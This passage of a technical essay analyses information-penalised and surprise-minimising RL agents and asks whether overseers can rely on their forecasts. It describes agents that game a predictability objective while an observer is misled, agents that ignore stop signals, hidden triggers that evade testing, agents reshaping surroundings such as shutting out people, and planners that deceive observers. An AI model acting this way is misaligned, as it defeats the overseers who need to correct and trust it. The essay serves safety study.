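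This affects how to read the test that Berseth and colleagues use to decide whether an environment is unstable, and therefore suitable for SMiRL. They measure the state entropy of an agent that minimises surprise, one that seeks novelty and one that acts at random, and add up how far the first two are above or below the random agent. A negative total means an agent can remove more entropy than it can add. The total was −10.4 for Tetris and +14.3 for the Atari game Berzerk.

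Suppose an agent acting at random hardly ever jams the light. Then both it and the novelty seeker face 1 bit of entropy per step, while the agent that minimises surprise can reach 0. The total is −1 for both lights, so the test classes a perfectly regular light as unstable. The test detects change that an agent could stop, whether or not the change is predictable.

RPC can also miss a regularity. Suppose a third light repeats the pattern red, red, green, green, and the agent can see only the present colour. After red, the next colour is red half the time and green half the time. RPC's encoder receives one observation at a time, so its code can't record the position in the pattern, and tracking this light takes 1 bit per step. PARL's model has the same problem because it predicts from the present state and action. SPAC can use earlier presses to detect the pattern, so its count drops to 0.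 Crutchfield and Feldman describe how, in general, regularities that an observer misses appear as randomness. If the room also had a dial showing the position in the pattern, an RPC agent could put the reading in its code and predict the light at 0 bits per step.

### Leaving the light behind

A SMiRL agent that counts only what it can see can satisfy its objective by going to the quiet room, which is this example's version of the dark-room problem. Without a task reward, it has no reason to prefer one quiet situation to another, as Furutanpey and Dustdar note about the maze. Leaving and jamming therefore score equally, and even a small K would make the agent prefer leaving.

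When the light is random, IC2 treats leaving the same way it treated hiding from the jumping particle. The full objective does not reward leaving, because the agent remains unsure of the colour. But the reward that Rhinehart and colleagues used in training penalises only changes in belief, so a belief that stays at 50/50 incurs no penalty.

An agent trained on that reward can't escape the alternating light so easily. If its model has learned the pattern, the agent still knows the colour at each step after leaving the room. Its belief switches between certainty of red and certainty of green while its average belief remains 50/50, so it is penalised 1 bit per step. The agent could therefore walk away from a chaotic light, but it would have a reason to go back and jam a perfectly regular one.

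This may help explain why hiding wasn't enough for the real IC2 agents. The particles in their two-room world didn't bounce off each other, so a good model could probably follow their paths for some time after they went out of view. The particles may have been more like the alternating light than the random one.

### Where the two aims meet and part

For a single observation $S$ and action $A$, the state entropy splits into two parts:

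$$H(S)=I(S;A)+H(S\mid A)$$

The per-observation bottleneck, applied to actions, lowers $I(S;A)$, the information the agent uses, while SMiRL lowers the sum of used and unused information. With the random light, that sum is 1 bit. An agent that tracks the light perfectly uses the whole bit, one that is right 80% of the time uses 0.28 bits and leaves 0.72 unused, and one that always presses red uses none. A penalty on the information used shifts information from used to unused without changing the sum, which falls only if the state has lower entropy.

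Neither part can be negative, so an agent can't use more information than its observations contain. Making the world predictable therefore serves both aims, because a light that is always red gives the agent no information. But using less information doesn't necessarily make the world predictable, since an agent can ignore its observations even in a completely chaotic world.

Always pressing red is as simple as a policy can be, but it leaves the entropy rate of the random light at 1 bit. This casts doubt on a remark by Jarne Ornia and colleagues that simpler policies lead to lower entropy rates. Their evidence comes from simulated robots, whose own bodies make up nearly all of the state, so simpler behaviour is more likely to mean a simpler trajectory there.

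Even there the evidence is mixed. Their comparison of PASAC with RPC also included DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and has no limit on information. Its entropy rates stand here beside RPC's:

| Agent | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 4.14 | 3.84 | 0.89 |
| RPC, 5 bits | 1.92 | 2.55 | 1.19 |
| RPC, 2 bits | 1.81 | 2.94 | 0.98 |

RPC was much more predictable than DDPG on Ant and HalfCheetah, but slightly less so on Hopper. Cutting RPC's information budget from 5 bits to 2 lowered the entropy rate a little on Ant and Hopper but raised it on HalfCheetah, so using less information did not reliably make trajectories more predictable.

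The two aims can also conflict, because an agent may have to use information to remove entropy. Suppose the agent can't jam the random light but can flip its colour, and flips it to red every time it comes up green. If SMiRL's statistics record the light only after each correction, they contain nothing but red, and the state entropy is 0. The agent still has to look at the light every time, so its policy uses 1 bit per step. (The policy can use more information than the recorded state contains because the agent also sees the colour before the correction.)

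Rhinehart and colleagues took part of their inspiration from Maxwell's demon, a famous case of this kind. The demon watches gas molecules in a container with two compartments, and opens and closes a door between them so that the molecules collect on one side. It seems to create order without increasing entropy elsewhere, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists resolve the paradox by including the entropy produced when the demon processes the information it needs. An agent that minimises state entropy has a reason to sort the molecules, while an agent penalised only for using information would do better to leave the door alone.

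## Can an overseer use the agent's own predictions?

RPC trains a latent model alongside the policy to forecast the codes the policy will act on. An overseer, a person or program that watches an agent and can stop it, might use these forecasts to see what the agent is about to do. The overseer could also treat a gap between forecast and outcome as a warning. Eysenbach and colleagues tested neither use, and much of the case for and against them therefore has to come from the method's design.

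### From forecast to alarm

The procedure needs no new training:

1. From the agent's present code, run the policy and latent model forward as in open-loop control, but without moving the agent, for as many steps as the overseer wants to see.
2. Let the agent act, and compare each forecast with the code and action that follow.
3. Stop the agent, or call a person, if the gap exceeds a threshold.

RPC's information cost is a natural measure of the gap for a forecast one step ahead. The overseer could set the threshold just above the highest value recorded over a long period of ordinary operation.

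Suppose one number in a car's code tracks the car ahead, and the encoder's standard deviation is 0.1. In steady traffic, the forecast is off by 0.05 and the average reading is 0.18 bits. If the car ahead brakes hard and the number jumps by 1, the reading rises to 72 bits. In rough traffic, where the typical error is 0.5 and the predictions are more spread out, the average reading is 2.35 bits, and the same jump raises it to only 4.4 bits.

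The alarm therefore works best in calm surroundings, where readings are normally low and steady, so a broken motor or a patch of ice will stand out. RPC training tends to lead the agent to such surroundings, which is the best argument for the proposal.

### What the alarm would miss

The alarm responds to events that the agent registers and did not expect, so a harmful act that goes as planned does not set it off. If a delivery robot always takes a short cut through a hospital ward, its latent model predicts the short cut correctly and the reading stays near zero. The overseer could detect the short cut only by looking at the forecast itself and recognising the ward in it.

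RPC also trains the agent to keep this alarm quiet, because the agent is penalised for the same quantity that the alarm measures. The agent can lower it by forecasting better, taking calmer routes or leaving information out of the code. Suppose tracking the people on a pavement takes 0.5 bits per step. With a penalty of λ per bit, tracking them is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.5λ per step. If the reward includes a large penalty for collisions, tracking people near the road will probably meet that condition. But if the reward ignores whether the car blocks a footpath, the encoder does best to drop information about that whenever λ is above zero. The code therefore tends to lose the things an overseer is there to watch, those that are hard to predict and absent from the reward.

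The comparison also relies on the agent's own encoder to represent what happened. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar scene a familiar code, the forecast will match the encoded outcome. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by comparing the actions the agent forecasts with the actions it takes.

### Reading the forecast

An RPC agent's code is a list of 50 unlabelled numbers. An overseer could train another network to translate the codes into positions or pictures, but that network can recover only what the code contains. It would fill in the rest with whatever was typical in its training data, so a translated forecast might show an empty pavement because the pavement was usually empty in that data.

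Actions are easier to interpret. A steering angle has a plain meaning, and an overseer with a good simulator could play the forecast actions forward to see where they lead. By the reasoning behind Lemma 5.2, if the agent uses an average total of $K$ nats over the steps in question, the probability of any event in those steps differs by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ between the real run and a preview in a perfect simulator. This bound applies even to events that the code leaves out. Guaranteeing probabilities within 10 percentage points over ten steps would limit the agent to about 0.003 bits per step, a hundredth of the 0.3-bit budget in the RPC experiments. Real previews may be much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

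The agent's predictions are likely to be worst in situations that its policy usually avoids, which is where an overseer needs them most. An overseer may well want to know what the agent will do if a child runs into the road or someone tries to switch it off.

The overseer could instead ignore the latent model and train a separate predictor on facts of its choosing. RPC might make this easier, since in You and colleagues' finger-spinning test, a new network predicted an RPC agent's actions three steps ahead better than a soft actor-critic agent's. A separate predictor seems the better basis for oversight, as long as it plays no part in training the policy. If it did, the agent would have a reason to signal to it, just as a SPAC agent has a reason to signal to its transformer.

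### Removing unpredictable actions

Another way to get readable forecasts is to train a model that predicts the physical state instead of a private code. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (Park and Levine, 2023) does this and also restricts what the agent can do. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning.) The method, PMA, learns a new set of actions before anyone specifies a task. The agent picks an abstract action $z$, a decoder turns it into a motor command, and a model predicts the next state from the present state and $z$. The decoder is trained to avoid commands whose results are hard to predict.

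A robot that never moved would satisfy that demand, so the objective also rewards variety:

$$\underbrace{-H(S'\mid S,Z)}_{\text{predictability}}+\underbrace{H(S'\mid S)}_{\text{variety}}+\text{information gain}$$

The first two terms add up to the information that the abstract action carries about the next state. The sum is 2 bits if four equally likely actions reliably lead to four different places, and zero if all four leave the robot standing still or if each one sends it to a random place. The last term rewards the agent for visiting states from which its model can still learn. Park and Levine estimate this term by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ.

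PMA was tested on 13 tasks with seven simulated robots, and each experiment had eight training runs. It did best on most tasks, and it was the only method of its kind to succeed with Ant, where other models' wrong predictions often left the robot on its back. Its predictions were also the most accurate. Enlarging an ordinary model from 256 to 2,048 units per layer didn't remove its errors, even though nothing in the simulator is random.

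The result most relevant to oversight is how accurately the learned models predicted a policy's return. Park and Levine trained policies entirely inside these models, on imagined runs of up to 200 steps, then compared the predicted return with the return each policy actually earned. PMA's predictions were generally only a little too high, while those of ordinary models were far too high. DADS, an earlier method that also restricts actions, had similarly small errors but earned much less reward, because its actions covered less of what the robot could do. These comparisons concern total reward, so they don't show whether the model would have predicted a particular accident.

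PMA's model can still fail in unfamiliar states, because a series of actions that each look safe may lead to one. Park and Levine therefore penalised the agent at test time for entering states where their models disagreed. An overseer could use the same disagreement as a second alarm, but it would not be enough alone. An ordinary model with this penalty, trained on PMA's data, matched PMA on HalfCheetah but did worse on robots that can fall over. Park and Levine explain that the penalty prevents only short-term departures from familiar states, while PMA's training also discourages actions that look harmless but cause a fall later.

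Park and Levine point out that drivers rarely need to model the many ways of breaking a car, but that some tasks do require unpredictable behaviour, and restricting actions is a disadvantage there. They prove a limit on how far a policy's real return can differ from the return of its closest PMA equivalent inside the model. The limit is very loose, so the case for PMA rests on the experiments. At a discount of 0.99, two returns can never differ by more than 200 times the largest single-step reward, but if the removed actions change the next-state probabilities by an average of 1%, they alone add 198 times that reward to the limit.

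### Predictable motion and legible motion

Jarne Ornia and colleagues count an agent as predictable if standard inference algorithms can easily work out its next state from its past ones. A person watching a robot has far less data than these algorithms and may not know the robot's goal.

Robotics researchers have separate words for the two situations. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes predictable motion as motion people would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out early. Suppose a robot reaches straight for the left of two cups standing side by side. The movement is predictable, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings out to the left first, the movement is less efficient but easier to interpret.

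*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a standard score for the legibility of a path $\xi$:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $P(g^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})$ is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after watching until time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to early moments. Suppose the weight falls linearly to zero over the reach. A straight path that leaves the probability at 0.5 until halfway and then raises it to 1 scores 0.63. A curved path that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 after a tenth of the time, and keeps it there, scores 0.82.

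RPC's latent model is like an observer who already knows the goal, because its input includes the code from which the policy acts. It can easily forecast the straight reach, and swinging out to the left would save no bits. Joint training therefore favours predictable motion over the legible motion that an overseer needs when unsure what the agent is trying to do.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that legibility and predictability can conflict for real observers. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects along a curved or straight path. One group rated how well the path matched what they had expected. Another group stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored more for being right early. This second group averaged 6.75 for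 the curved path and 5.73 for the straight path, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

The straight path matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and colleagues then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One person thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object. Each person in effect had a different prior. A movement that takes almost no bits to encode using the agent's latent model may take many bits using a person's prior.

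Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its intent clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a legible path could depart from the expected one. People understood the robot better when it stayed within that limit, but found the movement confusing and were less sure of the robot's intent when it went further.

### Planning around what an observer believes

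Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe an agent that plans its movements to influence what an observer believes. The agent crosses a maze where the observer can see it only in certain cells. It calculates what the observer would believe at each step, assuming that the observer expects a nearly optimal route and updates that belief by the rules of probability.

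They tested four aims. A legible agent makes its goal clear. An explicable agent behaves as though it has some sensible purpose, whichever purpose that is. The other two aims are to make the agent's next action or its next state easy to guess. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Aim | Route planned without the observer | Observer-aware route |
|---|---|---|
| Legible, left goal | −4.12 | −3.59 |
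| Legible, middle goal | −3.56 | −3.10 |
| Explicable | −1.51 | −1.05 |
| Predictable actions | −3.41 | −1.61 |
| Predictable states | −8.40 | −2.46 |

In the last row, the agent loses a point for each wrong guess, with later guesses counting slightly less, so planning for the observer removed about 70% of the errors. It also lengthened the journey from about 14 moves to about 18, judging by the movement costs. To make the middle goal legible, the agent took about 20 moves instead of 12, because it kept stepping in and out of view to strengthen the observer's belief. The explicable agent went straight through a visible cell that was consistent with all three possible goals, so it looked normal but didn't reveal which goal it had.

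When Lepers and colleagues rewarded only predictable actions, the agent found a way to satisfy the objective without doing its task. It entered a hidden corridor and kept choosing "down". The observer kept predicting "down" correctly while believing that the agent was somewhere else in the maze. An alarm that compared predicted and actual actions would never have gone off. Adding a small penalty for each move solved the problem in this maze, because the penalties for an endless run would add up, so the agent finished its journey. But an observer can still predict an action correctly while being wrong about where the agent is.

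The observers in these tests were mathematical models, so the scores show what would happen if people reasoned the way the models do. An agent that can calculate an overseer's beliefs can also use them to mislead the overseer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reviews planning methods that inform cooperative observers and mislead hostile ones, including work where both kinds watch at once. Whether such an agent is open or deceptive depends on what its designer rewards.

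### An aircraft whose steering reveals its position

In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) rewarded an agent directly for being easy to track. The agent controls a simulated aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. A tracking program starts with a rough estimate of the aircraft's position and velocity and updates it using only the steering commands. The program is given the aircraft's dynamics and the agent's policy, so it can calculate which positions would have led to those commands.

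A good way to stay near the point is to fly a tight circle around it, but the aircraft then banks at the same angle all the way round. The commands reveal that it is on the circle and nothing about where on it. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird therefore trained a second policy with an extra reward for accurate tracking. They flew each policy 14,500 times and measured the tracking error after 200 seconds:

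| | Task reward only | Extra reward for tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all runs | 274.3 m | 12.15 m |
| Average error, failed runs removed | 21.77 m | 12.15 m |
| Median error, failed runs removed | 3.85 m | 1.29 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |

The failed runs are the 31.8% of task-only runs in which the estimate left a one-kilometre region around the target. Removing them only from the task-only results favours the task-only policy, but its median error was still three times that of the more trackable policy. The more trackable policy gave up only 1.2% of the task reward, although it needed nearly five times as many training steps. Its path was still roughly a circle, slightly off-centre, and the tracking program had to combine commands from about two laps to work out the aircraft's full state.

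The tracking program was also overconfident. In one example run with the trackable policy, the true position was within one standard deviation of the estimate about a third of the time in each direction, compared with about two thirds for a well-calibrated program. With the task-only policy, it was about a quarter of the time or less. An alarm that used the program's standard deviations without correcting them would go off too often.

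Enriquez Fernandez and Bird didn't test human observers, and they acknowledge that people are unlikely to reason exactly as the program does. They argue that more revealing actions should still help, since no observer can recover information that the actions don't carry.

By that argument, some information penalties seem to hinder oversight. MIRACLE penalises the mutual information between the agent's state and its actions, which the tracking program needs. If the aircraft used a different bank angle in each of eight equal sections of its circle, the MIRACLE penalty would be 3 bits per step. The RPC penalty would be almost zero, because the agent could predict each section from the one before. An RPC agent could therefore reveal its position with little penalty, but it would have no reason to do so unless the designer added a reward for it.

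## The case for a safety benefit: robust behaviour that needs little feedback

An agent that uses few bits may be safer even if nobody reads its forecasts. Eysenbach and colleagues open their paper with most of the argument:

1. An agent that is charged for information learns to use less of it.
2. It then depends less on accidental features of its training environment, so it copes better with new ones.
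3. Corrupted observations do less harm, because the agent was ignoring most of what they changed.
4. The agent avoids risky manoeuvres, because they take many bits.
5. Its behaviour is simpler, so people can predict and test it more easily.

There is good evidence that a penalty reduces the information an agent uses. RPC agents kept to their information budgets, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, found a similar result in a robot's memory. Their simulated arm handled objects with one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never affected what the arm should do. With 512 masses, identifying the mass takes 9 bits, but the trained memory held only 0.03 bits during the grasp.

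The other claims have weaker support. RPC's robustness tests all used simulated walking and running robots, and a later comparison with more training runs found only a small advantage. Newer work covers robot arms and cameras, but it limits information in different ways.

### Corrupted inputs

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that if an agent ignores 99.9% of its input bits, corrupting a random bit is unlikely to change what it does. The chance is one in a thousand. But fog or a shaking camera changes many bits at once. If 1,000 random bits are corrupted, the chance that at least one of them matters is 63%. The agent's robustness therefore depends more on which bits it ignores than on how many.

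In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They replaced the part that passes visual features to the language model with a filter derived from the information bottleneck. The filter picks out features that vary together and suppresses isolated ones, which are more likely to be noise. Training it required no corrupted images.

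On four sets of simulated tasks, the most severe corruption cut the original model's success rate from about 96% to 40%, and the filtered model's from about 97% to 67%. When a real robot packed a doll under visual corruption, the filter raised its success rate from 20% to 50%.

This is the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond simulated locomotion, but it supports filtering more than it supports a small information budget. The filter can blur fine detail that a robot needs for precise work, so Fu and colleagues kept an unfiltered path beside it. Their model does not limit the total information that reaches its actions.

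### New situations

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, limited what a human demonstrator could see. People steered a real robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shapes. Some saw the full camera images, while others saw images with the hole masked or with random noise added. The robot then learned to imitate them, always from the full images. These are the success rates after training on a square and a star:

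| What the demonstrators saw | Demonstrators' success | Robot, new plus shape | Robot, new ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |

Zisselman and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the robot falls short of the best policy for each task. One term in the bound grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is how much information about the particular task reaches the demonstrator's decisions and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting $I$ to a quarter shrinks that term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

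The result supports limiting information, but not doing without feedback. Demonstrators who couldn't see the hole took between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many steps, depending on the shape, because they had to explore until the peg went in. The robot became more robust by learning to use feedback more, searching and correcting itself instead of relying on a known shape.

The $I$ in this bound is also different from the bits a policy uses per step. Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, applies an earlier theorem that separates two kinds of information. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between errors in training and errors in new situations is at most about

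$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+I(\phi;S)}{n}}$$

Here $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is the information the code $Z$ retains about the input $X$ beyond what the correct action $Y$ reveals, $I(\phi;S)$ is the information the encoder $\phi$ has stored about its training data $S$, and $n$ is the number of training examples. RPC's budget tends to reduce only the first quantity. The agent that memorised 500 mazes by their floor tiles stored 500 bits from 500 examples, which is too many for the bound to be useful.

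A designer can remove the second quantity by using an encoder trained on other data and leaving it unchanged. Wang warns that this may raise the training error, and a small gap is of little use if the agent performs badly everywhere. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), freezing the visual encoder of a small robot policy lowered its average success rate by 19.8 percentage points on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

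In reinforcement learning, the evidence is mixed. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, trained simulated robots whose mass changed from episode to episode. Their agent compresses its last ten steps of experience into a code that identifies the current conditions. They compared it with an agent that received the same ten steps uncompressed, over a wider range of conditions than in training:

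| Task | Return with the bottleneck | Return with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 365 | 419 |
| Hopper | 1,234 | 1,477 |
| Walker | 1,652 | 1,742 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,129 | 2,178 |
| Ant | 1,965 | 102 |
| Humanoid | 2,106 | 698 |

Compression hurt performance slightly on the three simpler tasks and helped a lot on the harder ones. Gu and colleagues' method came first among eight methods on only three of the six tasks in their table, though they write that it dominated five. On Humanoid, it beat an agent trained on a fixed rotation of masses by about 1%. The method also chooses its training conditions and trains its code to tell them apart, so the bottleneck may not account for all of the improvement.

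### Risky manoeuvres

The evidence that compressed agents drive cautiously comes entirely from simulation, and one of the two driving tasks included a large penalty for crashing. That penalty matters because an incentive to use less information discourages any manoeuvre that needs attention, whether or not it is dangerous. The incentive leads the agent to avoid overtaking, which is dangerous, but it could also discourage checking a crossing for pedestrians, which makes driving safer.

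As with tracking people on a pavement, the agent will make this check only if the crashes it prevents would reduce its reward by more than the penalty for the bits it uses. A low-information agent is therefore cautious only when its reward function penalises carelessness heavily enough.

One reply is that a designer can raise the crash penalty. This works for dangers the designer has thought of, but then much of the safety comes from the reward rather than the compression.

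### How much feedback an agent can give up

Without feedback, small errors add up. If random bumps move a car sideways by about 1 cm at every step, it will typically be 50 cm off course after 2,500 steps.

In an unstable system, errors also multiply. Consider

$$x' = 2x+u$$

where $x$ is the system's distance from its target, $x'$ is the distance one step later, and $u$ is the controller's correction. Suppose the controller knows $x$ to within a range of 1 mm. One step later, the range has doubled to 2 mm. The correction moves the whole range but can't narrow it. One bit of information, saying which half of the range the system is in, brings it back to 1 mm.

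The controller therefore needs at least 1 bit per step. With 0.3 bits per step, the range grows by a factor of at least $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.62, at every step. After 20 steps, it has grown from 1 mm to at least 16 metres.

This is a case of the data-rate theorem. If errors multiply by $a$ at every step, where $a$ is at least 1, a controller needs at least $\log_2 a$ bits per step on average to keep them bounded. In a system with several directions of movement, only the unstable ones add to this minimum. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general formula, which is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in those directions.

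*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) establishes how many different messages a controller needs if it receives one per step and random shocks disturb the system. The number is the whole-number part of $a$, plus one, so two messages, or 1 bit, are enough when $1 \le a < 2$. When $a = 2$, the controller needs three messages, although a code whose message length varies from step to step can still average about 1 bit.

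Keeping errors bounded is also a modest goal. With 1 bit per step and shocks of up to 1 cm, the best guarantee is that the system stays within 4 cm of its target if $a$ is 1.5, and within 20 cm if $a$ is 1.9.

RPC's latent model can't lower this minimum. Even a perfect model doesn't supply the missing bit, because each doubling of the error reveals differences that were too small to detect one step earlier. With 0.3 bits per step, an RPC agent can stabilise only systems whose errors grow by at most 23% per step. With 0.1 bits, the limit is 7%.

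Whether that is restrictive depends on how often the agent acts. Balancing a weight on a light one-metre pole takes about 4.5 bits of feedback per second. That is 0.045 bits per step for an agent that acts 100 times a second, but 0.45 for one that acts ten times a second. Simulated robots usually act many times a second, which probably helps explain how Walker stayed up on 0.3 bits per step.

An agent whose budget is below the floor must keep away from the unstable system or fail to control it. Keeping away is the clearest safety benefit, since a car that hangs back has more time before its errors do harm. But an agent that has to balance a load or fly an unstable aircraft can't keep away, so a tight budget is dangerous for it. Because the budget is an average, such an agent could save bits in calm periods and use them in difficult ones, if those are short.

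The controller built by Kostina and colleagues also shows why even an agent that uses little feedback has to check for rare events. Most of the time, the controller operates as if the shocks are small, and its single bit indicates which side of the target the system is on. Every so often, it uses the bit to check whether the system is still within the expected range. If not, it searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again. Without these checks, one large shock could push the system permanently out of control.

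### Would the agent notice a stop signal?

A person's signal to stop is also a rare event. Suppose it arrives at random, on average once in 1,000 steps. The information needed to watch for it is

$$0.001\log_2 1000+0.999\log_2\frac{1}{0.999}\approx 0.011\text{ bits per step}$$

This is under 4% of a 0.3-bit budget, so even a tightly compressed agent can spare it, though doing so may not be worthwhile for the agent. Most of the information is used at the moment of the signal, when stopping takes about 10 bits because the prior gave it a probability of one in a thousand.

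Suppose that obeying the signal earns $v$ more than ignoring it, and that stopping without a signal loses the same amount. The rule that gave the correct turn 80% of the time at the junction gives these results here, with the prior set to how often the agent stops in the long run:

| Value of obeying, $v$ | Signals the agent obeys |
|---|---|
| 9λ | 0% |
| 12λ | 76% |
| 15λ | 97% |
| 20λ | 99.9% |

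Below about 10λ, the agent ignores the signal. For a signal that comes once in a million steps, the threshold is about 20λ, so rarity raises it only slowly. These figures assume an ideal code, and RPC's bell-curve codes handle rare jumps less efficiently. If the signal moved one number in the code by ten times its smallest standard deviation, watching for it would take 0.07 bits per step, six times what an ideal code needs.

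In most tasks, $v$ is negative unless the designer intervenes. A delivery robot that stops delivers nothing, so it has no reason to obey, even under ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't penalise information use. An information penalty makes the problem worse by removing any responsiveness the agent might have had by accident. A robot trained without the penalty may slow down for a waving arm because it resembles an obstacle, but the penalty gives the robot a reason to leave the arm out of its encoding.

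No experiment here tested a stop signal, but Chen and colleagues found that an information penalty can weaken the influence of instructions on a policy. Their policy summarises each camera view in 48 pieces, and the written instruction influences what those pieces contain. This fixed limit raised average success on LIBERO to 97.0%, from 83.2% when the policy received all 256 patches of each view. Chen and colleagues then added an information penalty, called a variational information bottleneck, to the 48 pieces. On the tasks where only the instruction reveals the goal, success fell from 95.8% to 33.0%, because the penalty suppressed the instruction's influence on what the policy looked at. A policy without any instructions succeeded 9.2% of the time.

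The penalty therefore weakened the robot's response to instructions that it needed for its task. It would weaken the response to a stop signal even more if the signal earned no reward. A weaker penalty might have had a smaller effect, and the fixed limit of 48 pieces shows that compression doesn't always have this effect.

Robots can also neglect instructions even without an information penalty. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that replacing a noun in a robot's instruction usually reduced success less than replacing the whole sentence, though the size of the drop varied by task. When a robot can infer what to do from the scene, it can do well without attending closely to the instruction.

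One remedy is to include stop signals in training and give the agent a reward well above the threshold for obeying them. Another is to exempt the signal from the penalty, as Goyal and colleagues exempted everything except the goal, though the agent still needs a reason to obey. Designers can also build a switch that cuts the power, which works whether or not the agent notices. The switch is the most reliable option for a robot on the floor, but not for an aircraft in flight.

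The signal should also stay on, because RPC's encoder has no memory of a light that flashed once. A light that stays on adds almost no information for the agent to take in after the first step. Adding a memory is only a partial solution. Li and colleagues ran a standard memory test in which agents had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps, and none of 32 training runs met their criterion for success.

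### Rare behaviour and testing

If an agent can watch for a helpful stop signal using only 0.011 bits per step, it can watch for a harmful trigger using just as few. This weakens the claim that compressed agents are easy to test. A policy could behave well until it sees a particular road sign and then swerve, while staying far below its information limit. The average number of bits an agent uses is therefore very weak evidence of what it does on rare occasions.

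If the trigger comes up at random once in 1,000 steps on average, a tester needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it never comes up in the test environment, testing there will not reveal it.

A small information budget can still leave many cases to check. At 0.3 bits per step, an episode of 1,000 steps can use 300 bits, enough to distinguish $2^{300}$ courses of events. RPC made ordinary behaviour more regular in the finger-spinning test, which helps testers learn what the agent usually does, but accidents tend to happen in unusual situations.

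## The case for a hazard: when changing the surroundings is cheaper than watching them

An agent that watches something unpredictable uses bits at every step, but it may be able to pay once to stop the thing from changing. Suppose each bit costs λ in reward, the change saves $b$ bits at every step from now on, and the agent discounts later steps by γ. The saving is worth

$$\lambda b\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\frac{\lambda b}{1-\gamma}$$

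A one-off change that costs $K$ units of reward therefore pays when

$$K<\frac{\lambda b}{1-\gamma}$$

In the earlier example of a light that turns red or green at random, tracking the light takes 1 bit per step. If λ is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the agent gains by jamming the light if doing so loses it less than 5 units of reward. The penalty is only 5% of the reward at each step, but over a horizon of about 100 steps it adds up to the full reward for five steps.

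### What raises the threshold

The threshold rises with the agent's horizon. With γ at 0.9, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.5 to jam the light, and with γ at 0.999, it would accept up to 50. The threshold falls as the episode nears its end. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps left, the agent would accept a penalty of at most 0.48, so an agent that is going to jam the light does best to do it early.

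A higher price per bit also raises the threshold, but it has less effect on an agent that pays for information, which can track the light less closely, than on one that pays for the entropy of its surroundings. These are the highest costs each agent would accept for jamming the light, with γ at 0.99 and no quiet room to escape to:

| Price per bit, λ | Agent that pays for entropy | Agent that pays for information |
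|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 34 |
| 1 | 100 | 42 |
| 2 | 200 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 49 |

The last column levels off at 50 because an agent that ignores the light still earns half the reward by guessing.

If the light did not affect the reward, an agent penalised for information could ignore it without losing reward and would have no reason to jam it, though an agent penalised for entropy would still accept the losses in the middle column. An information penalty therefore gives an agent a reason to interfere mainly with things it has to watch to do its job. For a delivery robot these include people, because it has to avoid them. If watching the people in a corridor takes 0.5 bits per step, shutting them out is worth up to 2.5 units of reward at the original penalty per bit and discount factor.

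In RPC, the designer sets an information budget and the optimisation determines the penalty per bit. Suppose the budget is 0.3 bits per step. An agent that can't jam the light stays within it by pressing the right button 81% of the time, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.48 per bit. At that penalty, the agent would give up to about 33 of the 100 available units of reward to jam the light. If jamming reduces the reward by 5, the best policy within the budget jams the light in 70% of episodes and tracks it in the rest, for an average reward of 96.5 instead of 81. The penalty then falls to 0.05 per bit, but the agent keeps jamming. A tight budget can therefore create a strong incentive to reshape the environment even if the designer never chooses a high penalty.

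### From keeping a distance to stopping things

The experiments support steering much better than they support costly reshaping:

| Behaviour | Agent | What the agent pays for | Task reward at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance and overtakes less | RPC | Bits taken from observations | Yes |
| Goes round a slippery floor | PARL | Unpredictable next states | Yes |
| Clears rows in Tetris | SMiRL | Unfamiliar states | No |
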